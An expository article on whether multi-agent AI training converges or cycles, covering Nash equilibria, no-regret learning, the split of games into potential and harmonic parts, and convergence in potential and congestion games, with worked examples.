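# When multi-agent AI training settles into equilibrium and when it cycles forever

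## What does it mean for systems that learn together to settle?

In multi-agent learning, several machine-learning systems learn at once, and each system's results depend on what the others do. Examples include two copies of a chess program that improve by playing each other, and the pricing programs of rival shops that adjust to each other's prices. Over time, the systems' behaviour may settle, repeat in a loop, or keep changing with no visible pattern. Researchers study which of these to expect using game theory and dynamical systems theory (the mathematics of anything that changes over time by a fixed rule).

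Much of the practical interest comes from three settings. In self-play, a model trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same rate. *SPIRAL* (2025), which applies self-play to language models, lists the backgammon program TD-Gammon, AlphaGo and OpenAI Five among the method's past successes. In population training, developers keep a pool of agents, often including older versions, and train them against one another. In agent markets, people leave the searching, bidding and buying to AI agents, and *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates one for experiments. Learning programs already bid for display advertising and set prices on Amazon, as Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*.

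### One loss and several

Training a single model is the easier case. Its developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the model does its task, and gradient descent repeatedly changes the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The loss function stays fixed during training, so if the steps are small enough, each one lowers the loss and the model can't return to parameters it has left. It normally ends up near a local minimum, where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. The developers can also tell that training is making progress because the loss falls.

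When two systems learn together, each one's updates change the other's loss landscape. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, point out that deep learning relies on a guarantee of reaching a local minimum, and that this guarantee fails when several losses interact. For example, one learner might control a number x and try to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. When x and y are both zero, neither learner can gain by changing its number alone. But if both take gradient steps at the same time from anywhere else, every step takes them further from that point.

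When systems learn together, there is generally no single measure of progress that falls as training proceeds. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) contains an extreme example, a two-player game with smooth losses where the only point at which training could settle is a strict maximum, which a sensible training rule should avoid. Any reasonable algorithm must therefore either cycle or run off to infinite losses in this game.

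### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A combination of one action per player is called an action profile. In the tables below, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, and each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

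The first is a coordination game. Two firms each choose a data format, and they profit only if they choose the same one.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| **Format A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Format B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The second is Matching Pennies. Each player shows a coin; the row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
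| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In the coordination game, it is an equilibrium for both firms to choose A, and also for both to choose B. These equilibria are pure because neither firm randomises, and strict because a firm that switched alone would do worse. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium. From heads–heads, the column player would switch to tails, then the row player would switch to tails, then the column player would go back to heads, and then the row player would too, which returns them to heads–heads.

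Its equilibrium requires mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's actions. If both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing. The coordination game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm picks A with probability one third, but it is unstable. If both firms pick A slightly more often, A gives both a higher payoff than B, so they pick it more often still. Most games combine shared and opposed incentives, and any finite game can be split exactly into a part of each kind.

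John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly mixed, but his proof does not show how players can reach one. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) reports that seven decades of work have produced no learning rule that needs little computation at each step and reaches an equilibrium in every game from every starting point. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proved a stronger result, that in some games every possible dynamic fails to converge to the Nash equilibria.

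The theorem is narrower than it sounds because, as Biggar and colleagues explain, its proof needs a demanding definition of convergence and a three-by-three game with special numerical coincidences in its payoffs. In almost all games some dynamic does converge, such as one that computes an equilibrium in advance and moves straight towards it. But computing the equilibrium is hard, and nobody has an efficient general method for it, even with two players. The researchers conjecture that if any quickly computable rule worked in every game, finding equilibria would also be easy, which computer scientists generally doubt.

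### How the players learn

Players in training usually do not know the equilibrium, and may not know the game. They can still keep score. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by playing the single best fixed strategy throughout:

Regret(T) = max over p of ∫₀ᵀ [u(p, z(t)) − u(x(t), z(t))] dt

Here x(t) is the player's mixed strategy at time t, z(t) is the other players' strategies, u is the player's expected payoff, and p ranges over all fixed strategies. Suppose the column player showed heads 60 times in 100 rounds of Matching Pennies. Always showing heads would have earned the row player 60 − 40 = 20, so a row player who earned 5 has a regret of 15. A player has "no regret" if total regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round tends to zero or below.

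The standard way to achieve this is follow-the-regularized-leader, or FTRL, a family of learning rules that favour what has paid best so far, softened by a penalty that keeps play mixed:

x(t) = the p that maximises ∫₀ᵗ u(p, z(s)) ds − h(p)

The integral is what p would have earned up to now, and h is the penalty, or regularizer. Without h the player would jump to a new action every time the lead changed hands. If h(p) is the sum of pₐ log pₐ over the actions a, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely, FTRL becomes exponential weights:

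xₐ = exp(yₐ) / Σ exp(y_b)

where xₐ is the probability of action a, yₐ is the total payoff that a would have earned so far, and the sum runs over all actions b. An action that is 2 points ahead of its only rival therefore gets odds of e² to 1, or a probability of about 88%. The version in separate rounds, known as multiplicative weights, multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × its latest payoff) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The number η is the learning rate.

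In continuous time, exponential weights is the same thing as the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection:

dxₐ/dt = xₐ (uₐ − ū)

The left side is the rate at which the probability of action a changes, uₐ is the payoff of a against the others' current strategies, and ū is the player's average payoff, weighted by the actions' probabilities. An action becomes more likely when its payoff is above average and less likely when it is below. Suppose both firms in the coordination game start by choosing A and B with equal probability. Then A's payoff is 1, B's is ½ and the average is ¾, so the probability of A rises at a rate of ½ × ¼ = ⅛. An action that starts at probability zero stays there.

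*A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) gives the regret bound for this rule. A player's total regret never exceeds the logarithm of the number of actions, however long play lasts. In Matching Pennies, that limit is log 2, or about 0.69 of a point. Players can keep their regret this low without finding the equilibrium.

### Four long-run outcomes

The simplest outcome is a fixed point, a state that the learning rule leaves unchanged. It is attracting if every path that starts close enough converges to it, as paths near A–A do in the coordination game. A fixed point need not be an equilibrium, though. Under the replicator equation, a firm that plays A or B with certainty never changes its strategy, so the mismatch A–B is also a fixed point. But if there is even slight randomness in the firms' strategies, they move away from it.

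Learning can also approach an attracting cycle, a closed loop that draws in nearby paths, so players who start somewhat differently end up going through the same sequence. The classic example is Lloyd Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing for a tie. Under fictitious play, each player always chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past play. In the continuous-time version, almost every path of these averages converges to a hexagon and goes around it forever, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) recount in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*.

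Poincaré recurrence is motion that returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, without settling. Unlike an attracting cycle, it doesn't pull neighbouring paths together, so players who start a little further from equilibrium stay on a wider orbit indefinitely. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) learning is recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game (one player's gain is the other's loss) that has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In Matching Pennies, for example, the players circle the 50–50 equilibrium.

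Chaos is bounded motion that follows a fixed rule but is irregular and usually impossible to forecast far ahead, because tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. Even simple games can produce it. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study multiplicative weights in a congestion game with two options, such as two roads that each get slower as more drivers take them, and find chaos alongside stable cycles. When learning happens in separate rounds, chaos is possible even if a single number describes the whole state. In continuous time it takes at least three numbers, because a classical theorem leaves only fixed points and cycles as possible limits when there are two.

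One way to study how often learning settles is to draw the payoffs at random and let the players learn. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, did this for two players with many moves each, and found fixed points under some conditions and cycles or chaos under others. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that when players have very many actions, the range of conditions under which learning converges to a stable fixed point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Real games are not random, and the structure of an auction or a board game may help learning converge, so these results are better read as a warning against assuming convergence than as an estimate of how often it fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that cycles and chaos can be transient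 or come and go, so a finite training run may also be hard to classify.

### The average and the model that ships

If all players have no regret, the average record of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in any game. Suppose a referee draws an action profile from a probability distribution every round and tells each player their part. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by ignoring the referee and always playing one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium belongs to this set, but the set is usually much larger, and the record need not converge to any one member. In Shapley's game, the players have no regret in the long run, but their averages keep moving around the hexagon.

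In two-player zero-sum games, the players' separate averages do approach a Nash equilibrium. But the average, taken over all the strategies used during training, can be very different from the last iterate, the strategies in use at the end. In Matching Pennies, the average tends to 50–50 while the players swing from mostly heads to mostly tails and back. Someone who stops training at an unlucky moment might be left with a player that shows heads 90% of the time, and an opponent who noticed would win an average of 0.8 points a round. Mertikopoulos and colleagues observe that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems may have equally good regret, so a regret analysis would not reveal this problem.

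A developer can deploy the average strategy directly when it is a short table of probabilities. But averaging the weights of several neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the developer would have to keep many past versions and pick one at random each time. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which treats the tuning of language models to human preferences as a game, rejects storing past models this way because of its "enormous storage and computation overhead" and requires the final model itself to be close to equilibrium. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) points out that the average also includes the bad play of early training.

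Outside zero-sum games, averaging the players' strategies may not preserve their payoffs. Suppose the two firms alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B. They always match and earn an average of 1.5 a round. Each firm's average strategy is an even split between A and B. If both firms used that split independently, they would mismatch half the time and earn an average of 0.75 a round.

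Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show how weak the guarantee can be. They start from a coordination game with actions A and B and add an inferior copy of each, A⁻ and B⁻, which works just like the original except that using it incurs a small penalty. The copies are strictly dominated, meaning that another action earns more whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players play A⁻ in half the rounds and both play B⁻ in the rest. If a match is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.1, each player earns 0.9 a round. Always playing A would have matched only half the time and earned 0.5, and the same goes for B. So neither player has any regret, even though every action they played was strictly dominated. This measure of regret compares actual play only with a single fixed strategy, so it misses the gain from playing A whenever a player used A⁻.

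This is true of the no-regret condition itself, but most learning rules in use do better than the condition requires. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a broad class of no-regret rules stop playing strictly dominated actions in the long run, and their argument extends to a form of exponential weights.

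## How can a game be split into shared and conflicting incentives?

Most games mix the pure conflict of Matching Pennies with the pure common interest of the data-format game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proved that every finite game is the sum of a game with aligned incentives, a game of pure chasing, and a remainder that gives no player a reason to prefer one action over another. To add games with the same players and actions, one adds their payoffs cell by cell. The split can be calculated by hand for a small game, and it doesn't depend on how the players learn.

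### From payoffs to gains

The first step is to replace the payoffs with the gains from changing action. Draw a dot for every action profile, and join two dots with a line if a single player can get from one to the other by changing action alone. Two players with two actions each give a square, and three such players give a cube. Each line then carries the gain of the player who moves:

D(a → a′) = uᵢ(a′) − uᵢ(a)

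Here a and a′ are the two profiles, i is the player whose action differs between them, and uᵢ is that player's payoff. Reversing a switch changes only the sign of the gain. This network of gains is called the deviation flow. In Matching Pennies, each switch in the cycle that starts and ends at heads–heads raises the switching player's payoff by 2. In the data-format game, the row firm gains 1 by moving from A–B to B–B, and the column firm gains 2 by moving from A–B to A–A.

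This step discards some information. Suppose the row player gets 5 extra points whenever the column player shows heads. The row player can't influence this bonus, so the gains from switching stay the same, and so do all the equilibria. Candogan and colleagues call such payoffs the nonstrategic component. To remove it, they hold the other players' actions fixed, average a player's payoff over its own actions, and subtract that average from each payoff. For example, if the other firm in the data-format game picks A, a firm gets 2 or 0 depending on its own choice, so the nonstrategic part is 1 and what remains is +1 or −1.

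The nonstrategic part doesn't affect which profiles are equilibria, but it can determine how good an equilibrium is for the players. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 point for defecting and 2 points if the other player cooperates. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, yet each player always gains exactly 1 by defecting. The benefit of cooperation is entirely nonstrategic, so removing that part makes mutual defection look like the best outcome for everyone. Candogan and colleagues prove that changing only the nonstrategic part of any game can make its pure equilibria coincide with the outcomes that nobody can improve on without hurting somebody else. So when researchers speak of aligned or shared incentives in this setting, they mean that the players' gains follow one function, even though following it may lead to an outcome that is worse for all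 of them.

### Heights and circulations

That function is the potential. Give every action profile a a height φ(a). The differences in height along the lines form a flow of their own, and the gradient map turns heights into that flow:

(grad φ)(a → a′) = φ(a′) − φ(a)

A game is a potential game if its deviation flow is the gradient of some function φ, so that a player who changes action alone gains exactly as much as φ increases. In the data-format game, φ is 2 at A–A, 1 at B–B and 0 at the two mismatches. In the prisoner's dilemma, φ is the number of defectors. Because φ returns to its starting value around any closed loop of such changes, the players' gains around the loop must add up to zero. In Matching Pennies they add up to 8, so no such φ exists.

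The opposite case uses the divergence, which is the sum of the gains on all the lines that leave a profile:

div(a) = Σᵢ Σ_b [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)]

The sum runs over all players i and all their actions b, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. A game is uniform harmonic if the divergence is zero at every profile. Candogan and colleagues call these games "harmonic"; the word "uniform" distinguishes them from a wider class introduced in later work. In Matching Pennies, the column player gains 2 by leaving heads–heads and the row player loses 2 by leaving it, so the sum is zero. In general, at any profile of a uniform harmonic game, the possible gains from one player changing action add up to the same amount as the possible losses, counted across all players.

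### Finding the closest potential game

Most games satisfy neither condition. The method is then to look for the heights whose gradient comes closest to the deviation flow, in the sense of least squares:

choose φ to minimise Σ [D(a → a′) − (φ(a′) − φ(a))]²

with the sum over all lines. This works like fitting a straight line to scattered data. At the minimum, a small change to any single height must leave the error the same to first order. Differentiating with respect to the height of profile a shows what this requires: the errors on the lines that leave a must add up to zero. But that is the harmonic condition. Whatever the best-fitting potential fails to explain is therefore automatically a harmonic flow, and no third kind of flow is left over. The two parts are also at right angles to each other, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole.

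The Helmholtz decomposition, the general theorem about flows on networks, allows a third part made of circulations around triangles, but games have no such part. Each triangle in a game's network represents one player switching among three of its own actions, and the gains around it sum to zero because they are all differences in that player's payoff.

The last step turns the flows back into payoffs. In the potential part, each player gets φ minus its average over that player's own actions. Subtracting this and the nonstrategic average from the player's payoff leaves the harmonic part. This makes the three components unique. As Legacci and colleagues point out, a split into just a potential and a harmonic game is unique only up to strategic equivalence, because nonstrategic payments can be moved from one to the other without changing what any player gains by switching actions.

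Shapley's rock-paper-scissors splits into a harmonic part and a potential part. The harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets ½ and the loser gets −½. The potential part gives both players ½ whenever they do not tie. Together, the parts give the winner ½ + ½ = 1 and the loser −½ + ½ = 0. The players compete over who wins, but they share an interest in avoiding ties.

Bichler and colleagues turn the split into a single number, potentialness, which they propose as a predictor of whether learning will converge:

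P = ‖D_pot‖ / (‖D_pot‖ + ‖D_harm‖)

D_pot and D_harm are the two parts of the deviation flow. The size ‖·‖ of a flow is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. Potentialness is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a uniform harmonic game. Bichler and colleagues compute a potentialness of 0.36 for Shapley's game.

Games with more players have more room for conflicting incentives. If two players have h actions each, it takes h² − 1 numbers to specify the potential part and (h − 1)² to specify the harmonic part, according to Candogan and colleagues. With two actions each, that is three numbers for the potential part and one for the harmonic part. For ten players with two actions each, their formulas give 1,023 and 4,097. The harmonic part grows faster because each new player adds a separate set of gains, which may not match the single potential function that all players share.

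### Equilibria of the two parts

A finite potential game always has a pure Nash equilibrium. At least one of its strategy profiles has the highest potential, and no player can gain there by changing only their own strategy.

Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium. At a pure equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action alone, so the gain from each such change is zero or negative. In a uniform harmonic game, these gains add up to zero, so each must be exactly zero, and every player is indifferent between all its actions at that profile. Only special payoffs meet this requirement, such as those in a game where every player always gets zero.

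Candogan and colleagues prove that every uniform harmonic game has an equilibrium in which each player picks all their actions with equal probability, as in Matching Pennies. They also prove that at any equilibrium of a harmonic game, players are indifferent between all their actions, including those they never use, so a player loses nothing by moving away from the equilibrium alone. If two players have the same number of actions, the even mixture is the only equilibrium for almost all payoffs. When the numbers differ, more equilibria are possible. For example, every uniform harmonic game between a player with two actions and a player with three has infinitely many.

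### A family that runs from conflict to cooperation

A simple family of games shows how the parts trade off. Take γ times a coordination game, in which both players get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and add 1 − γ times Matching Pennies, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 2γ − 1 | γ − 1, 1 − γ |
| **Tails** | γ − 1, 1 − γ | 1, 2γ − 1 |

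We can follow the Matching Pennies cycle around the square and compute the gain from each switch. From heads–heads, the column player switches to tails and gains (1 − γ) − (2γ − 1) = 2 − 3γ. The row player then switches to tails and gains 1 − (γ − 1) = 2 − γ. The other two steps repeat these gains in the same order.

The harmonic part has to be the same all the way around, because at each corner of a square what comes in must go out. The best fit is the average gain, 2 − 2γ. The column player's gain is γ below this average and the row player's is γ above it. These differences of −γ and +γ are the potential part. They are the gradient of a potential with height γ when the coins match and 0 when they do not. Each part has four lines, so its size is twice the number on a single line, and

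P = 2γ / (2γ + 2(2 − 2γ)) = γ / (2 − γ)

| γ | Column's gain from breaking a match | Row's gain from restoring it | Harmonic part | Potential part | Potentialness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | ±0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | ±0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | ±0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | ±0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | ±1 | 1 |

An equal blend of the two games has a potentialness of only one third, because Matching Pennies has gains of 2 where the coordination game has gains of 1. The equilibria change at γ = 2/3, which strongly affects where learning ends up. Below this value, the column player wants to mismatch, and the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. Above it, both players want to match, and heads–heads and tails–tails become strict equilibria.

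At γ = 2/3, the column player doesn't care what happens and the row player wants to match. The split treats this one-sided wish as half shared and half conflicting. The same happens in a three-player example from Candogan and colleagues, in which a driver wants to avoid sharing a road with two others who don't care where that driver goes. Half of the wish becomes a shared interest in keeping apart, and the other half becomes a chase in which the two others pursue the driver. The two others have neither desire in the original game, because the two halves cancel for them when the components are added back together. The components are therefore parts of a calculation, and each one need not correspond to a player's motive.

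Candogan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the closest potential game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, meaning that no player can gain more than a certain amount by changing strategy alone. This limit shrinks with the harmonic part. It equals twice the size of the harmonic part, divided by the square root of the smallest number of actions that any player has. The limit can be very loose. At γ = 0.5, the closest potential game has an equilibrium at heads–heads, where the theorem limits the gain from deviating to about 2.8, but the column player can gain only 0.5.

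### Why the units matter

The numbers in the table depend on how each player's payoffs are scaled, which is a weakness because payoffs represent each player's own preferences and have no common unit. Tripling all of the column player's payoffs would not change how that player ranks the options, including gambles. But at γ = 0.5 it would raise the column player's gains from 0.5 to 1.5. All four gains around the square would then be equal, so the game would be uniform harmonic. Its potentialness would fall from one third to zero, even though the equilibria would stay the same.

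The same rescaling works for every γ below 2/3, with a factor of (2 − γ)/(2 − 3γ). At γ = 0.65 the factor is 27, and it lowers the potentialness from 0.48 to 0. Above 2/3 this factor would be negative and would reverse the column player's preferences. Multiplying by (2 − γ)/(3γ − 2) there produces an exact potential game, with a potentialness of 1. Rescaling can never move a game in this family from one side of potentialness ½ to the other. If both players' gains around the square are positive, their average is always larger than half their difference, so the harmonic part stays larger. If the column player's gain is negative, the potential part stays larger.

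*Decomposition of games* (Abdou, Pnevmatikos and colleagues, 2019) examined such changes systematically. Doubling the row player's payoffs in Matching Pennies gives gains of 4 and 2, so the harmonic part is 3, the potential part is ±1 and the potentialness is ¼. Another of the paper's examples gives the row player a second, identical copy of tails. The contest is unchanged, but the standard split now has a potential part, and the potentialness is about 0.23. This makes the split awkward to apply to software agents, because whoever writes the interface decides whether two ways of doing the same thing count as one action or two.

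Their remedy is to attach a positive weight μ to every action of every player. In the form that later work uses, a game is harmonic if some choice of weights satisfies

Σᵢ Σ_b μᵢ(b) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)] = 0 at every action profile a

Uniform harmonic games are the case where all the weights equal 1. Giving each copy of tails a weight of ½ corrects for the duplicate. Letting the weights differ between players, but not between one player's actions, corrects for payoffs in different units. In the γ family, weights of 2 − 3γ for the row player's actions and 2 − γ for the column player's make the sum zero everywhere. Both weights are positive exactly when γ is below 2/3, so all the games in that range are harmonic in this wider sense, even those with a potentialness close to ½.

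Abdou and colleagues also attach weights to the other players' actions. Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, leave these out because a rescaling of payoffs can absorb them without changing which of two actions a player prefers. They illustrate the weighted definition with a siege. An army can attack or hold back, and a fortress can defend itself or not:

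| | Defend | Do not defend |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | −3, 1 | 2, −4 |
| **Hold back** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The players chase each other here too, but the four gains around the square are 2, 5, 3 and 1. Suitable weights are 1 for attacking, 5 for holding back, 2 for defending and 3 for not defending. When the army attacks a defended fortress, it gets 3 less than if it held back, and the weight of 5 makes this −15. The fortress gets 5 more than if it had not defended itself, and the weight of 3 makes this +15. Dividing each weight by the total of that player's weights gives an equilibrium, in which the army attacks with probability 1/6 and the fortress defends with probability 2/5. This method works in every harmonic game, and the equilibrium no longer has to be an even mixture.

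With all weights set to 1, the siege has a potentialness of 0.35, almost the same as Shapley's game. But suitable weights make the siege entirely harmonic, while no weights can do this for Shapley's game. At a tie in Shapley's game, each player would gain by switching to the action that beats the other's, and neither would lose by any switch, so the sum of these gains can't be zero under any positive weights, as a harmonic game requires. A potentialness of ½ isn't a boundary in general either, since a chase around a square with gains of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a potentialness of 0.55 but is harmonic with suitable weights.

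Abdou and colleagues show that, for any choice of weights, every game splits into a potential part and a part that is harmonic with those weights. The choice of weights affects which potential game counts as closest. A potentialness figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the payoffs were scaled, and comparisons are safest between games whose payoffs share a natural unit, such as money in an auction. Scaling can also change the path of learning without changing the equilibria. Under the exponential weights algorithm, for example, tripling a player's payoffs has the same effect as tripling that player's learning rate.

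### Harmonic is not the same as zero-sum

Zero-sum games are an imperfect model of conflict, because some of them give the players no reason to cycle through strategies. Suppose each of two players may take a point from the other, and the transfers cancel if both do so. One player's gain is always the other's loss, yet each is better off taking the point whatever the other does. This is also a potential game, whose potential is the number of players who take, and it has a strict equilibrium where both take. Candogan and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that the zero-sum and potential classes overlap.

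Legacci and colleagues show that a two-player zero-sum game is harmonic, with suitable weights, if it has an equilibrium in which both players use every action with positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes is an example. If the three pairings are worth 1, 2 and 3 points, the unweighted split gives a harmonic part with equal stakes of 2 and a potential part containing the differences from 2, but with the right weights the whole game is harmonic.

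Conversely, the siege is harmonic but not zero-sum, because the payoffs add up to −2 when the army attacks a defended fortress. But if we multiply the army's payoffs by 6 and the fortress's by 5, the totals of their weights, and then remove suitable nonstrategic payments, the payoffs add up to zero in every cell. The same procedure works for every harmonic game. So every harmonic game is a zero-sum game with rescaled payoffs and added nonstrategic payments, but not every zero-sum game is harmonic.

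One could also split any two-player game into a common-interest part, where both players get the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum part, where they get plus and minus half the difference. This split is simpler than the harmonic one but misleading. Candogan and colleagues give an example in which each player gets 1 for one action and −1 for the other, regardless of what the opponent does. The players do not interact, but the simple split produces a zero-sum part with the same payoffs as the point-taking game. The harmonic split avoids this by also moving each action's average payoff against an opponent who picks at random into the potential part. Ranking systems that separate players' general strength from rock-paper-scissors effects use much the same idea.

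We learn very little from knowing that a game with more than two players is zero-sum. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that adding a player whose loss is the negative of the other players' total loss makes any game zero-sum.

### A split for neural networks

All of this requires a table with a payoff for every action profile. Two neural networks that train against each other have no such table, because what each one chooses is a setting of perhaps millions of continuous parameters. Letcher and colleagues, extending work that Balduzzi and others began in 2018, therefore split the derivatives of the losses instead. Let player i control the parameters wᵢ and try to lower the loss ℓᵢ. Put the players' gradients together in one list:

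ξ(w) = (∂ℓ₁/∂w₁, …, ∂ℓₙ/∂wₙ)

Simultaneous gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction −ξ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of ξ, and its entries show how much one parameter's gradient changes when another parameter moves. Like any square matrix, it is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part in exactly one way:

J = S + A, with S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. When there is only one loss, J contains its second derivatives and is symmetric, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. If A is zero everywhere in a game with several losses, the players are in effect descending a single function, and the game is a potential game. If S is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call it a Hamiltonian game, after the equations that physicists use for systems that conserve energy.

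The game with losses xy and −xy is Hamiltonian. Its gradients are ξ = (y, −x), so the Jacobian J is antisymmetric, with +1 and −1 off the diagonal and zeros on it. If the players follow their gradients in continuous time, ½(x² + y²) stays constant and they circle the equilibrium. With finite steps, each step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it.

The method suits neural networks because it doesn't require writing out the full Jacobian, which would have a trillion entries for a million parameters. Letcher and colleagues need only the Jacobian's product with the gradient, which they use to correct the direction of training. Computing that product takes about as much computation as two extra passes of backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients.

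In the γ family, the two splits agree. If each player's parameter is the probability of showing heads, the entries of S have size 2γ and those of A have size 2(2 − 2γ), twice the potential and harmonic gains, respectively. In other games the two splits differ, for several reasons.

The Jacobian split misses a player's fixed preference for one action. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so the gradients are constant and J is zero everywhere. The game therefore counts as both potential and Hamiltonian under the definitions of Letcher and colleagues. It is purely potential in the split of Candogan and colleagues, which fits the fact that both players move toward defection. The Jacobian approach assumes that parameters can take any value, so it does not account for probabilities stopping at 0 or 1.

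The two methods also give different results for games in which the players have different numbers of actions. Suppose one player has two actions and the other has three. In one of the basic uniform harmonic games for these players, each cell with nonzero payoffs gives them 3 and −2, or −3 and 2, respectively. The unequal payoffs compensate for the different numbers of possible moves, but they also make the Jacobian's two off-diagonal blocks differ in size, so the Jacobian has a symmetric part.

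A more basic difference is that Candogan and colleagues split the game itself, so each part is also a game, while Letcher and colleagues split a matrix at each point, and the pieces need not come from any game. Suppose one player, who controls x, has the loss xy², and the other, who controls y, has a loss of zero. The off-diagonal entries of S are then y and the rest are zero. Any function whose mixed second derivative is y must contain the term ½xy². But the second derivative of that term with respect to y is x, and the corresponding entry of S is zero. So no potential function has S as its matrix of second derivatives, even though S is symmetric everywhere.

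The Jacobian split also depends on how the players represent their strategies. A neural network usually computes a score, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability. If two players learn Matching Pennies this way, each player's loss is curved in its own parameter. This curvature appears on the diagonal of J, which always belongs to S, so the game is no longer Hamiltonian. It is still harmonic, because its payoff table has not changed.

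## When is training sure to settle?

Learning is sure to settle in potential games, the games with no harmonic part, as long as the players change their strategies one at a time or all together in small steps. The players in these games in effect climb one shared function, much as a single model in training descends its loss.

### Four drivers and two roads

The standard example is a congestion game, in which players choose among resources that get worse as more players use them. Suppose four drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes for every car on it, and road B takes 15 minutes plus 5 for every car. The potential is

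φ = −Σ over roads [t(1) + t(2) + … + t(n)]

where n is the number of cars on a road and t(j) is the travel time there with j cars. When a driver leaves a road with n cars, the sum loses the term t(n), which is that driver's travel time. When the driver joins the other road, the sum gains the new travel time. So φ rises by exactly the number of minutes the driver saves.

| Cars on A | Cars on B | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | φ |
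|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 40 | – | −100 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 20 | −80 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | −75 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | −85 |
| 0 | 4 | – | 35 | −110 |

If all four drivers start on A, the first to switch saves 20 minutes and the second saves 5. After that nobody wants to move, because any driver who switched would then take 30 minutes.

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that this happens in every finite potential game. Each improving move raises φ, so play never returns to an action profile it has left. Because there are finitely many profiles (16 here), play must eventually reach one with no improving moves, which is a pure Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know φ or choose their best move, as long as each move is an improvement. Monderer and Shapley also proved that every potential game is equivalent to some congestion game, so the example is more general than it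 looks.

The argument does not show that play settles quickly. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million profiles, and play may pass through many of them as φ rises. In 2004 Alex Fabrikant, Christos Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is, in general, as hard as any problem in a large class of local-search problems for which no fast general method is known.

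### When everyone learns at once

Under the replicator equation all players adjust their probabilities together and continuously. Let φ̄ be the expected potential when the players randomise independently. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, use the fact that the derivative of φ̄ with respect to the probability of an action equals that action's expected payoff, up to a term that is the same for all of the player's actions. Inserting the replicator equation gives

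dφ̄/dt = Σᵢ Σₐ xᵢₐ (uᵢₐ − ūᵢ)²

where xᵢₐ is the probability that player i picks action a, uᵢₐ is that action's payoff and ūᵢ is the player's average. The right side is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so the potential never falls. It stops rising only when all the actions that a player still uses pay the same. In the data-format game with both firms at 50–50, each firm contributes 1/16 and φ̄ rises at a rate of ⅛.

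If players start with some probability on every action, they can't converge to a fixed point that isn't an equilibrium. At such a point, some unused action would have a higher payoff than average, so its probability would grow as play came near. To converge there, that probability would have to shrink to zero.

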